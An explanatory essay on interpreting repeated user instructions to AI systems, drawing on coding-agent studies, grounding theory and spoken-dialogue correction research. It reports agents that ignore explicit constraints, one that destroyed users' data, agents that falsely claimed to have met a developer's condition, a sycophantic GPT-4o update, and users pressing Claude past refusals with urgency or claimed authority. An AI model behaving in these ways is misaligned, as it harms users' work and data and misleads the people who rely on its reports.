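# Frustrated repetition and durable preference: how agents that learn from users should read repeated instructions

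## What a repeated instruction can mean

Many AI systems now learn from the people who use them. An assistant may change its next answer after a complaint, keep a note about the user for later conversations, or supply data for training the model that everyone uses. A person who gives the same instruction three times presumably means it, so repeated instructions seem useful for such learning. But people also repeat themselves when the system has ignored them, and then the repetition is as much evidence of that failure as of what they want.

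Programming supplies clear cases, because developers now hand much of their work to coding agents, which are programs that use a large language model to read a project's files, edit them and run commands. In case A, a developer asks a coding agent for a function and adds "don't add comments", meaning the explanatory notes that programmers leave in code for human readers. The agent includes comments anyway. The developer repeats the instruction, and the agent rewrites the function but leaves the comments in. Ten minutes after the first request, the developer types the instruction a third time, in capitals. In case B, the same developer calmly says "don't add comments" once in each of three sessions (continuous conversations or working periods) spread over two weeks, and the agent complies each time.

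Case A is common. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. The most common breakdown, found in 38% of these episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit constraint. Some agents kept ignoring a request after repeated pushback. Unwanted code comments are a familiar complaint too. In *Cursor ignores my user and project rules around code comments*, a post on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, a developer describes redundant comments that kept appearing despite standing rules against them.

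A program that counts repetitions gets three in both case A and case B. The cases differ in when the developer spoke and what the agent did in between, which the count leaves out. The second and third messages of case A are re-prompts, new attempts at a request the system has just handled badly. Had the agent obeyed at once, the developer would have spoken once, so case A contains one wish and two failures to carry it out. In case B the developer raised the matter on three separate occasions, with different code on the screen each time, and could have let it drop on any of them.

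The system's shortcomings also contribute to the repetition in case B. Without memory, each conversation "starts cold", as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, and whatever the developer said last week is lost. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) identifies having to specify everything again as the main source of user friction, meaning a passing obstacle that makes the user repeat something. Forgetting explains why the developer had to repeat the instruction, but not why they still wanted code without comments. The three remarks are informative because that preference persisted.

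Even an agent with a memory can fail to follow instructions it has stored. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) took corrections that one developer had given to coding agents over about two months and tested whether agents respected them in new tasks. With Mem0, a system that stores notes from past conversations and retrieves the relevant ones, the agents still broke 57.5% of the applicable preferences. The test was small, with 29 checks from one person's work, but it shows how a calm remark in a third session could be a re-prompt for a rule the agent has already stored. Tang and colleagues found that failures also cluster in time. A session had a breakdown with probability 0.519 if the previous session in the same project had one, and 0.336 if it did not. These figures cover breakdowns of any sort, and difficult projects might account for some of the clustering. Even so, a repeat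 in a new session is not necessarily a fresh, independent statement of the wish.

Counting how often a user repeats an instruction misses two things that linguists call dialogue acts and grounding. A dialogue act is the function an utterance performs in a conversation, such as asking, requesting, agreeing or complaining. The same words can perform different acts, so "don't add comments" is a plain request at the start of a session but largely a complaint the third time a user says it in ten minutes. Grounding is how two speakers establish that something said has been understood and accepted. Between people, a nod or an "okay" is often enough. A coding agent can say it accepts an instruction and then fail to follow it, so the only acknowledgement worth much is the code itself. Zhou and colleagues describe agents that acknowledged a correction, retrieved the right note, restated the rule in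 their plan and then broke it in the finished work.

### Lasting wishes and annoyed users

When a user repeats an instruction, it is easy to confuse whether they are annoyed with whether the wish will last. The capitals in case A mainly suggest annoyance, but a hasty reader could take them as evidence of a deep and permanent dislike of comments.

A durable preference is one that would still hold in later sessions, within some range of situations, even if the system had made no mistake. The last condition excludes demands that exist only because something went wrong. The range of situations is the preference's scope, which might be a single project, one programming language or everything the person writes. A one-off instruction applies only to the current task, however often or forcefully the user states it.

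Duration and annoyance combine in four ways, and all four occur in practice.

A lasting wish stated calmly is the easiest to handle, and a user who makes its duration and scope clear doesn't need to repeat it. Case B is one example. Another, from Zhou and colleagues, is "in this project, do not add new dependencies" (dependencies are outside code packages that a program relies on). Their system stores this as a project rule the first time the user says it.

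Users can state temporary wishes just as calmly. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies", an example from the same paper, expires when the refactor (reorganising code without changing what it does) is finished. A user who has asked for concise answers in general may say "be detailed this time" without giving up that preference, whereas "From now on, be more detailed" would replace it. Only the words about time distinguish these two requests, so a system that tracked just the topic, or the number of requests for detail, would miss the difference.

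An angry instruction can express a passing wish. In one episode from Tang and colleagues' collection, an agent was meant to enable passwordless login but instead made changes that, by the developer's account, destroyed existing users' data. When the agent's next changes threatened to delete the data again, the developer swore at it at length, then told it to stop implementing anything and only plan a safe recovery. That order applied only during the emergency, since nobody would want a coding agent that never implements anything, but the wish behind it, that agents should not delete user data, is very durable.

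A durable preference stated in anger is the combination most likely to mislead. "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping" is an irritated message about one incident, but Zhou and colleagues turn it into a standing rule to remove temporary files before finishing any task that may create them. The word "again" expresses irritation, but it is also evidence that the wish applies beyond this incident. A plainer example appears in the forum post *Cursor &lt;&gt; Sonnet 3.5 tells me what code it will modify*, whose writer had added an instruction to the settings, where it would apply to every later conversation, telling the model to edit code without announcing the edits first. The instruction ends, "You are wasting my time and my tokens." A filter that discarded heated messages as venting would have discarded a preference the writer had deliberately made permanent.

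Some existing tools track either a user's frustration or their lasting preferences, but not both. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes software found in a leaked copy of Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. The software appears to flag profanity, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating" by simple pattern matching. According to Alex Kim, a developer who analysed the leak, the flag has no effect on the model's replies and only lets the company track whether frustration rises or falls between releases. This is a sensible use of a crude signal because it doesn't involve predicting what any user will want later. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark for the effects of agent memory, includes instructions for extracting lasting facts about a user. These exclude the user's momentary emotion and, separately, one-off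 task requests.

Capitals in a repeated instruction may not be a sign of annoyance. Anthropic advises Claude Code users that emphasis such as "IMPORTANT" or "YOU MUST" can make the model follow an instruction more reliably, so a user may type in capitals for that reason. In case A, the timing makes anger the more likely explanation, but a developer who knew the advice might type the same message calmly.

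In case A, ten minutes of re-prompts don't show how long the developer will want code without comments. The developer may dislike comments in all code. Or this code may be going on a presentation slide, where comments wouldn't fit, and the developer will want them as usual in next week's code.

### Where a repeat can leave a trace

How much a wrong guess costs depends on where the system acts on it. A repeat can affect the current reply, the agent's memory of this user, or the weights of a model that all users share. (Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour.)

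In the current reply, a system that gives the repeated instruction too little weight adds the unwanted comments a third time. One that gives it too much weight may strip every comment from the file, including those that colleagues wrote years ago. The developer who complained on the Cursor forum seems to have foreseen this, because the same list of rules that prohibits redundant comments also prohibits deleting existing ones. Most mistakes at this level do little harm. In 90.5% of the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues classified, the developer lost only effort and trust, and just 11 episodes involved damage to a system that was hard to reverse. The mistakes are also correctable, because the user is present and can object. In the Claude Code sessions analysed in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), people pushed back after about 46% of prompts, while the agent stopped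 to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

Agent memory is information that a program stores outside the model's weights and gives back to the model in later sessions. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's memory consists of text files, some written by the user and some by the agent based on the user's corrections. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, distinguishes a stored fact, which the agent reasons over, from a stored preference, which it applies as a standing instruction. The agent will therefore apply a mistaken preference repeatedly. If it saves the note "never write comments" for the slide-making developer in case A, it will leave comments out of a tutorial for beginners months later, where they were the point, and the developer may have no idea why. Missing a real preference does less harm, but the situation in case B then continues indefinitely.

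Published advice differs on what to store. Anthropic's tips for experienced users recommend ending every correction with a request that the agent add a rule to its instruction file, but they don't address how long the correction should apply. They also recommend sharing that file with the whole team, so a rule that came from one person's momentary frustration can end up applying to everyone. Anthropic's documentation on memory suggests adding a rule when the user retypes a correction from the previous session, as in case B. But it also suggests adding one when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, and case A meets that test within minutes. The voice assistant in the *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) stores an inferred preference only after consistent evidence across sessions, which case B could provide but case A could not. Anthropic also warns that overlong instruction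 files cause the model to ignore some of their rules, so every one-off instruction stored by mistake makes the real preferences a little less likely to be followed, and users a little more likely to repeat them.

Changes to shared weights have the widest effect. They are made through reinforcement learning, in which a training program gives a number, the reward, to each thing a model does and adjusts the model so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rewards derive from human judgements. Typically, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. The reward model then scores the first model's responses. Companies can also use implicit feedback, which is evidence about what users want taken from their behaviour or ordinary conversation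 instead of from a rating. A re-prompt is an obvious example. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor converts users' responses to its coding model into rewards and can release a retrained version as often as every five hours.

If a repeated instruction is misread in training, the model changes even for people who never gave it, and users can't remove the error by editing a file. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that included, among other changes, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept such behaviour in check,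 and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. An irritated "DON'T ADD COMMENTS" leaves even more room for error because it is much less explicit feedback than a deliberate thumbs-up.

The shared model should learn from case A to leave comments out when someone asks for that. A crude reward that only marked the commented code as bad could teach it to leave them out for everyone. The shared model has little to learn from case B unless a great many other developers want the same thing, so the preference belongs in that developer's memory file.

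## Why people repeat themselves in conversation

People repeat themselves to each other as well as to machines, and many theories of conversation have trouble explaining why. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers avoid giving more information than the situation requires, and linguists often read this as a rule against telling people what they already know. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued that asserting what everyone already takes for granted is trying to do something already done, which would make repetition pointless.

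In *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue*, Walker (1992) studied why people repeat themselves, using recordings of a Philadelphia radio programme that gave callers financial advice. One caller, Ray, asks whether his mother's investment income prevents him from claiming her as a tax dependent. The host, Harry, tells him it does. "It does," says Ray. "Yup, that knocks her out," says Harry. Both remarks repeat Harry's first answer. Walker calls a remark an informationally redundant utterance if it states something that a speaker has already said or that follows from what a speaker has said. In *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning*, Walker reports that about 12% of utterances in 55 calls to the programme were informationally redundant.

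Walker tested two other explanations for repetitions like Ray's, that the speaker is asking a question or is filling silence, against 171 redundant utterances from 24 radio calls. Only 28 had the rising intonation of a question. The other speaker confirmed 50 of the 171 with a word like "right" and never denied one, which would be strange if they were real questions. The utterances also didn't tend to come with the false starts and "uhh"s of someone stalling. Checking whether people mainly repeat the things that matter to their plans would have been a stronger test, but Walker left that for later work.

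Walker argues that a ban on redundancy makes sense only if listeners remember everything, draw every inference at once and believe whatever they hear, and if the speaker's effort is the only effort worth saving. Real listeners forget, miss implications and disagree, so redundant utterances serve a purpose. She sorts them by function into three groups, which she calls attitude, consequence and attention.

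An attitude utterance shows what a listener makes of the other person's remark. Harry tells a caller that she can move her retirement savings "without penalty", and she repeats "Without penalty" in a flat, falling tone. This proves that she heard him, and because she raises no objection, he can also assume that she believes him. But a listener can understand a remark without accepting it. When Harry recommends putting 15 thousand dollars into a two-and-a-half-year certificate, another caller, Ruth, checks the details by repeating them as a question. He confirms them, and she rejects the advice by replying, "Gee. Not at my age."

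Consequence utterances state what already follows from the conversation. Harry explains that individual retirement accounts were open only to people without a pension plan, and the caller mentions that his employer has one. Harry says, "Then you're not eligible for eighty one." The caller could have worked this out, but now both know that they have drawn the same conclusion.

Repetitions in the attention group bring a known fact back to mind when it is useful. For example, someone who proposes walking to work along Walnut Street adds "It's shorter", although their companion knows the route. In another conversation, Harry advises a caller to spread out her money, all of which is in six-month certificates. After fourteen utterances about retirement, he repeats both the advice and the fact about the certificates, so that she has the reason in mind when she decides. As in Harry's case, 35% of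 the 171 utterances came at some distance from the original remark.

Repetition can improve results as well as reassure people. In computer simulations for her thesis, *Informational Redundancy and Resource Bounds in Dialogue*, Walker found that redundant utterances helped when the agents had limited attention or powers of inference, and when the task left little room for error or needed close agreement. A developer who restates a rule halfway through a long coding session, before the agent has broken it, may be doing so for the same good reasons.

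Some of these findings apply poorly to repeated instructions. In 52% of the 171 cases, the speaker was repeating the other person's words, as Ray does, so only 48% resemble a user restating their own request. The callers and host were also mostly exchanging facts and advice, which a listener can accept just by believing them, while an instruction requires the listener to act.

### Reactive and proactive repetition

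Walker's account mainly covers speakers who repeat something before anyone shows a need for it. Baker, Gill and Cassell (2008) call this proactive redundancy in *Reactive Redundancy and Listener Comprehension in Direction-Giving*, and contrast it with reactive redundancy, which follows a sign that the listener is confused. Speakers repeat an instruction reactively when the listener showed no sign of having taken it in, and proactively when the listener has already accepted it but they want to emphasize it or give a reminder.

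Proactive and reactive repeats can have identical wording, but they differ in whether the content has entered the common ground, meaning what both people take to be shared between them. A proactive repeat usually restates something already in the common ground, while a reactive repeat restates something the speaker has said but the listener has not accepted. For example, "Don't add comments" is reactive when a user types it again under a function full of comments, and proactive when they type it again after an hour of clean code. Proactive repeats spare listeners the embarrassment of admitting they are lost but may waste everyone's time, whereas reactive repeats take up time only when the listener has shown a need for them.

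Baker and colleagues studied what sets off reactive repeats in 12 pairs of students. In each pair, one student (the giver) knew the building and the other (the receiver) did not. In each of three rounds, an experimenter walked the giver to a spot and back. The giver then explained the route, with no map and no time limit, and the receiver had to lead the experimenter there. Coders marked each of the giver's clauses as redundant if it held only information already stated or implied, and noted what the receiver had just said. In one exchange, the receiver asks whether to go right, then "or left?", and the giver repeats the instruction to go left after leaving the second floor.

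About a quarter of the givers' utterances were redundant, with individual figures from 17% to 38%. This is double the rate on Walker's radio programme. Baker and colleagues suggest that a misunderstanding on the radio is easy to put right, whereas one wrong turn in a building can make the goal impossible to reach. The rate also depended heavily on what the receiver had just done:

| Receiver's preceding utterance | Giver's utterances that were redundant |
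|---|---|
| Incorrect statement ("take the third right" for the second) | 52.2% |
| Abandoned utterance ("Then I'll turn…") | 48.7% |
| Question | 41.0% |
| Explicit statement of not understanding | 27.3% |
| None of these | 24.0% |

The increases in redundancy after incorrect statements, abandoned utterances and questions were all statistically significant. The small increase after explicit statements such as "I didn't follow that" was not, which is surprising because such statements signal confusion so plainly. But there were only 44 of these cases, of which 12 were redundant. The rough 95% interval for that proportion is 16% to 42%, so the true rate could be no higher than usual or about as high as after a question. The experiment therefore can't show that givers ignore open admissions of confusion.

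Two other results limit what a single repeat can show. Receivers gave no coded verbal sign of trouble most of the time, so even at the lower rate of 24%, those moments produced most of the redundancy, roughly four in five redundant utterances when calculated from the numbers in the statistical tests. Some of these will have been proactive, and others will have responded to signs that this coding left out. Among pairs who could see each other, for instance, givers repeated more after the receiver's gaze shifted towards or away from them.

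After a question, givers also repeated themselves more to strangers (52% of utterances were redundant) than to friends (37%). Baker and colleagues think people give strangers fuller answers to avoid the awkwardness of further confusion, while a friend will simply ask again. So two people may repeat themselves at quite different rates to the same confused listener if one is a friend and the other a stranger.

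### How many times has the speaker said it?

The theory of grounding behind "accepted" and "not accepted" comes from Clark and Schaefer's *Contributing to Discourse* (1989). They argue that each contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, a speaker offers an utterance for the listener to consider. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it. The contribution is complete when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes.

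In one of their examples, a man asks, "how much does Norman get off", meaning time off work. Another man says "pardon", the first repeats the question word for word, and the second answers, "oh, only Friday and Monday". Clark and Schaefer treat this as one question that took four turns to ask. The first man asked only once, because his first attempt failed, and the same is true of the developer in case A.

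The second man's answer matters more here than his "pardon". Clark and Schaefer point out that if he had replied "about six hundred pounds a month", he would have revealed a misunderstanding of "get off" that neither man had noticed. Coding agents usually fail in this way. They seldom ask for clarification and instead confidently produce work in which the developer finds the misunderstanding.

Clark and Schaefer's acceptance is about understanding, but people can understand something without consenting to it, as Ruth demonstrated. In *Conversation Acts in Task-Oriented Spoken Dialogue*, Traum and Hinkelman (1992) broke grounding down into small actions that people perform with their utterances, much as they perform requests or promises. For example, a speaker can initiate a piece of content or repair it, and a listener can acknowledge it or request a repair. Traum later extended his treatment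 of acknowledgement to include acceptance in the sense of agreement.

DAMSL, the scheme for labeling recorded conversations that Baker and colleagues adapted, separates a listener's comments on understanding from comments on agreement. "Pardon" signals that the listener did not understand. "Without penalty" repeats the speaker's words, which reassures the speaker that the listener understood. "Gee. Not at my age" is a rejection, which DAMSL classes under agreement.

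A user's re-prompt has the form of a request, but it also rejects the work the agent just delivered and repairs an earlier message that failed. A classifier that assigns it only one of these labels will therefore lose information.

### Repeats addressed to language models

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, applied these ideas to conversations with language models. They examined WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they used MultiWOZ, a dataset in which a person plays the assistant. They sorted turns by whether the speaker moved the conversation forward, tried to clear up an uncertainty, or addressed a failure.

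Repeats are classified as re-prompts, which address a failure. A reformulation restates a request, in the same or different words, because the last attempt failed. A repair corrects a misunderstanding, as in "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python." In a restart, the user gives up on the conversation and makes the request again in a new one within 30 minutes. Proactive repetition has no category of its own, so the resulting rates don't measure how often people calmly restate a rule that the model is already following.

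Averaged over the two collections of chats with models, 5% of users' turns were reformulations and 18% were repairs, compared with 4% and 3% in chats with a human assistant. People restated requests about as often to a person as to a model, but they corrected the model's responses much more often. In WildChat, 10.7% of sessions by returning users were restarts. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as higher than the rate of repair within a conversation, which seems inconsistent with their figure of 18%.

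All the rates are approximate. GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages, and the researchers checked its labels against human ones on 108 messages, of which only 10 were repairs and 11 reformulations. It did reasonably well, scoring 0.74 and 0.78 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. The tasks also differ, since MultiWOZ consists of staged conversations and WildChat users ask for anything from code to relationship advice.

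The best predictor that a user would address a failure was that they had already addressed one. In WildChat, the chance that a user's first turn addressed a failure was 0.12, but after one such turn, the chance that the next turn would also address a failure was 0.30. In Bing Chat, it rose from 0.08 to 0.32. One failure may cause the next, for instance by leaving wrong material in the conversation that the model then builds on. But hard requests and demanding users would produce the same pattern, and the figures aren't enough to separate these explanations.

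Shaikh and colleagues also trained a model to predict, from the user's message alone, what kind of turn the user would take next. It scored 0.61 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Some requests, such as a block of code pasted in with no question, are evidently likely to cause problems no matter who answers them. But most of what determines whether the user will have to try again was not visible in the request.

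Assistants could prevent some of these failures by asking for clarification, but in the chat logs models did so in only 2% of their turns, while users asked the models to clarify in 6% of theirs. In 45% of turns the models wrote more than the user had reasonably asked for. These logs come from older models, but the habit persists. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) gives an example in which a DeepSeek model identifies the source of the trouble, answers incorrectly anyway, and corrects its answer only after the user intervenes. People talking to a model mostly have to wait for it to make a mistake, whereas Baker's direction-givers could respond to questions and half-finished sentences.

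*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the same categories to a much larger sample of 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from April and May 2026. About half contained friction, defined broadly as anything that slows the user's progress. Users made a repair in 49.7% of the conversations with friction and reformulated in 22.3%. They restarted in just 0.8%, but the analysis could not follow people who opened a new chat.

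Repairs led to a productive outcome, such as a clarification or a better result, in 61.8% of cases, and corrections of factual errors did so in 76.8%. Shao and colleagues found that rewording a request without changing its substance was less successful. This comparison is not an experiment, and people may reword when they can't tell what went wrong, which could explain some of the difference. Baker and colleagues had suggested that repeating information suits a listener who has misheard or forgotten. A model reading typed text doesn't mishear, but it can lose track of an instruction in a long conversation, and a plain repeat may help then. If it has misinterpreted the instruction, the same words are likely to produce the same misinterpretation.

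### Evidence about the listener

In the direction-giving experiment, the givers' repetition varied with how well the receiver seemed to understand the route. The route itself stayed the same, and a giver who said "left" three times did not want the receiver to turn left more than a giver who said it once. This suggests that, in general, a reactive repeat is primarily evidence about the listener.

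The rule fits the evidence on coding agents. Baumann and colleagues sorted the users in their sessions by behaviour, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps correcting the agent while pursuing a stable goal. Users who changed their goals partway through were much rarer, accounting for 4.6% of the sessions in which people left almost all the coding to the agent and 8.0% of the others. A run of corrections therefore usually means that the agent hasn't yet delivered what the user wanted from the start.

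A repeat shows that a message has not had its intended effect, but the message itself may be to blame rather than the listener. Shao and colleagues traced 38.6% of friction to the model alone and 19.4% to the user alone, mostly through vague requests. The remaining 42% came from an incomplete request combined with a wrong guess by the model.

The rule is hard to apply when a user repeats a standing instruction because the agent has broken it. Suppose a developer tells an agent to mark tasks as done only after explicit approval, and the agent agrees. It then marks one as done without approval, and the developer repeats the instruction. The timing makes this repeat reactive, but its content was already in the common ground, which is supposed to indicate a proactive one. Baker and colleagues could treat the two criteria as one because their receivers only had to understand the route while the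 giver was talking, and walked it afterwards. An agent acts during the conversation, so it can understand and accept an instruction and still not carry it out.

Such cases are common. Tang and colleagues attributed 74% of the episodes in which an agent broke an explicit constraint to a failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received. They attributed only about 4% of all episodes to lost context. Causes are hard to judge from a log, and their automated judge agreed with human experts on the cause 72% of the time, but the gap is too large for judging errors to explain. Agents can also falsely signal that they have accepted an instruction. Over a quarter of the episodes in which an agent misreported its own work also involved a broken constraint, and the agent reported that it had met the developer's condition when it had not.

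When a developer repeats a rule after the agent breaks it, the repeat shows that the agent failed to comply, and also that the developer still holds the rule and thinks it covers the present case. A developer who had stopped caring about the rule could have let the breach pass. This evidence of a continuing preference adds more when the rule is older, because a rule made a month ago has lasted through a month of other work, while one made ten minutes ago has hardly had time to lapse.

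Refusals are another exception. Shao and colleagues describe users who tried to get Claude past a refusal by pleading urgency, appealing to emotion or claiming authority. Claude had understood the request and declined it, so repeating it shows the user's determination more than any failure to understand. Walker gives a similar example between people in *Information and Deliberation in Discourse*. A passenger in a car says that something is on fire up ahead, then adds, "I can't see what's on fire, but something is." The repetition adds no evidence of a fire, but it shows that the passenger stands by the claim when a listener might begin to doubt it. Walker considers this weak support for a claim, and repeating an instruction is even weaker evidence of what the user will want in the future.

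Experience with an unreliable listener can also turn reactive repeats into proactive ones. A developer whose agent filled Monday's code with comments may begin Tuesday's session with "no comments". The developer is responding to Monday's failure, though nothing has gone wrong on Tuesday. Shaikh and colleagues' 30-minute limit on restarts would exclude this repeat, and someone reading only Tuesday's log could not tell the precaution from a new request.

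## Recognising repeats and escalation

Before a system can interpret a repeat, it must match the new message to an earlier one, decide whether the user is retrying a failed request or asking for something new, and measure any increase in forcefulness. Much of the research on these steps comes from voice assistants and telephone systems, where speech recognition errors have made repeats common.

### Matching a message to an earlier one

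The simplest method is to count shared words. It would catch all three messages in case A, but would miss a developer who switches from "don't add comments" to "just give me the bare code". *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists several methods that compare meaning instead. Some use a dictionary of related words. Others use sentence embeddings, where a neural network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers.

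Matching utterances by meaning finds somewhat more repeats than matching their text. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) examined 555 conversations with a commercial system that books appointments and directs people to the right department. Approximate text matching marked 8% of users' utterances as repeats, and a similarity measure of the kind used with embeddings marked 9.6%. The figures were 2.1% and 4% in a comparison dataset built mostly in the laboratory, perhaps because people with a real appointment to book are less willing to let a mistake pass.

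Speech adds another difficulty because transcription errors can hide a repeat. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Rephrase Detection for Reducing Friction in Dialogue Systems*, describe an assistant that hears "play jacking the ball" as "play jack in the fall". If it hears the second attempt correctly, the two transcripts share little wording or meaning, although the user said the same thing twice. Comparing the sounds of the two requests would reveal the repeat.

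Even a word-for-word repeat doesn't prove that anything went wrong. In *Characterizing and Recognizing Spoken Corrections in Human-Computer Dialog*, Levow (1998) studied 7,752 utterances to SpeechActs, an experimental voice system, and found that about 500 phrases made up almost 6,700 of them. Many were commands such as "next message", which people repeated to move through a list. Developers presumably type "continue" and "run the tests" to coding agents in the same way.

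### Trying again or asking for something new

Wang and colleagues built ContReph, a model for Amazon's Alexa, to separate retries from new requests. Earlier detectors compared two requests at a time and chose the most similar pair. When a user's request to "play tyler hero explicit" failed, such a detector chose "play tyler hero explicit by jack harlow" as the rephrase because it shared the most words. The correct rephrase was "play tyler hero by jack harlow", which got a satisfactory response.

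ContReph takes the whole session, including the assistant's replies, as one sequence of text. It also encodes the number of seconds between each turn and the original request, since people tend to retry quickly. It then marks where the successful rephrase begins and ends, or returns none if no candidate scores high enough.

Wang and colleagues trained ContReph on 600,000 sessions labelled by an older statistical model, then tested it on 5,463 sessions in which human annotators had found a rephrase that the older model missed. They published only a range for one baseline and the differences from it. These figures imply that ContReph identified the exact rephrase in roughly 67% to 72% of the test sessions. The best detector that compared pairs did so in about 40% to 45%. Timing information added only 1.4 percentage points, so nearly all the improvement came from using the rest of the conversation.

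ContReph's task is narrower than the one a learning system faces. In one session, a user says "Open the blinds", then "Open the blind", and finally "Open the right blind", which works. Only the last is labelled as the rephrase, although the second was also a re-prompt. Successive turns also had to be less than a minute apart, so ContReph could not connect the remarks in case B, or even the messages in case A if the agent took several minutes per attempt.

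Some cases are ambiguous even to a human reader. In a session labelled as containing no rephrase, a user asks how far away Twin Lakes, Iowa, is, and the assistant can't find it. The user then asks the same question about Fort Dodge and Storm Lake and gets answers. These look like new requests with similar wording, but both towns are near Twin Lakes, so the user may have been working around the failure.

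The user's reaction to the system's last turn can help reveal a problem. In *Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction*, Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (1999) analysed 443 exchanges in which a Dutch train timetable system checked what it had heard. The system checked either explicitly ("Do you want to go to Swalmen?") or implicitly, by building its assumption into the next question ("When do you want to travel to Swalmen?"). For each possible sign of trouble, they calculated precision, the share of replies with that sign that followed a problem, and recall, the share of problems that were followed by a reply with that sign.

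Repetition was a mediocre sign of failure. After an explicit check, repeated information had 60% precision and 24% recall, while the absence of a "yes" had 88% precision and 94% recall. After an implicit check, repetition improved to 89% precision and 62% recall, but corrected information, such as a different station name, reached 100% and 92%. This last result rests on only 29 problems. Still, in both conditions, the best evidence of failure was how the reply related to what the system had just said.

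A correction also needn't mean that the conversation went badly. In *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs*, Komma, Chandrasekarasastry and colleagues (2023) give an invented example in which someone asks for the Giants score and gets the New York football team. The user replies, "no i meant the san francisco giants baseball team", and immediately gets useful information, so they count the conversation as high quality. Their model for spotting poor conversations on Alexa had an F1 score of 0.81, where F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The best method that combined scores for individual turns reached 0.77. On shopping questions, which were not in the training data, the model's score fell to 0.60.

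*Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar sorting for chatbots. A language model sorts users' next prompts into refinements, which try to fix a failed response, and follow-ups, which show that the response met the user's goal. Some prompts fit neither category. For example, a developer might see a working function and only then decide that it should also handle dates. The request has changed, but the first response did not fail.

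### How people corrected a train timetable system

Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts (2006), in *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, made one of the most detailed studies of what people do after a machine mishears them. They used recordings of 39 students telephoning TOOT, an experimental system for finding train times. Two of the researchers labelled each of the 2,328 user turns as a correction or not, and linked each correction to the turn it corrected. They found 672 corrections (29% of all turns), which fell into five types. The examples below all correct "I want to go to Boston on Sunday".

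| Type of correction | Example | Share of corrections | Recognition error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "I want to go to Boston on Sunday" | 39% | 45% |
| Omission | "I want to go to Boston" | 32% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | "To Boston on Sunday" | 19% | 72% |
| Addition | "To Boston on Sunday at 8 p.m." | 8% | 90% |
| Addition and omission | "I want to arrive Sunday at 8 p.m." | 2% | not given |

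A detector that looked only for repeated wording would therefore miss most corrections. TOOT recognised plain repetition better than the other types, but still often missed it.

Callers' corrections depended heavily on how the system had failed. When TOOT rejected a turn as unintelligible, 59% of corrections were repetitions. When it misrecognised a turn, about a third were repetitions, and omissions were more common. This is probably mainly because TOOT's rejection message asked callers to repeat themselves.

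TOOT's design also affected how often users had to correct it. Users made an average of 1.3 corrections per task with a version that asked for one item at a time and confirmed each answer, and 7.1 with a version that let them take the lead and confirmed nothing. The tasks were of the same kind, so the difference came from the system. This makes repeat counts from different assistants hard to compare.

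Litman and colleagues then trained a program to detect corrections. It learned a list of if-then rules from features such as a turn's length, the pause before it and the speech recogniser's confidence. One rule labels a turn as a correction if it lasts at least 3.9 seconds, is less than about 54% silence and follows a turn that the recogniser was unsure about. This rule was right 153 times and wrong 10 times.

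The best set of rules misclassified 15.72% of turns. Assuming that no turn was a correction would have misclassified 28.99%, and assuming that every turn after a rejection was a correction would have misclassified 25.70%. The rules found 71% of the corrections, and 75% of the turns they flagged were corrections. Identifying the type of correction was much harder, and a version of the rules that tried to do so recognised only 34% of plain repetitions as such.

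### Speaking more clearly and being understood less

When a machine misrecognises their speech, people often hyperarticulate, speaking with exaggerated clarity, typically slower and louder, with wider swings in pitch. Litman and colleagues heard some hyperarticulation in 52% of corrections and 12% of other turns. TOOT misrecognised 70% of the hyperarticulated corrections, compared with 52% of the other corrections.

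In an example that Levow calls an error spiral, a user asks for the price of AT&T shares and hears about Hewlett-Packard. The user asks again and hears about Data General, then asks a third time and hears about Hewlett-Packard again. Finally, the user tries "American Telephone and Telegraph", and the system responds, "Excuse me?" Krahmer and colleagues cite Levow's finding that the chance of a recognition error was 16% after a correct recognition and 44% after an incorrect one.

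Oviatt, Levow and colleagues (1998), in *Modeling global and focal hyperarticulation during human–computer error resolution*, explain how the spiral could sustain itself. Speech recognisers of the time compared a user's speech with patterns learned from recordings of people who had not just been misunderstood. After an error, users hyperarticulated, switching to the careful speech that people use with someone who is hard of hearing. This matched the patterns less well, so the recogniser was more likely to fail again, which gave the user another reason to hyperarticulate.

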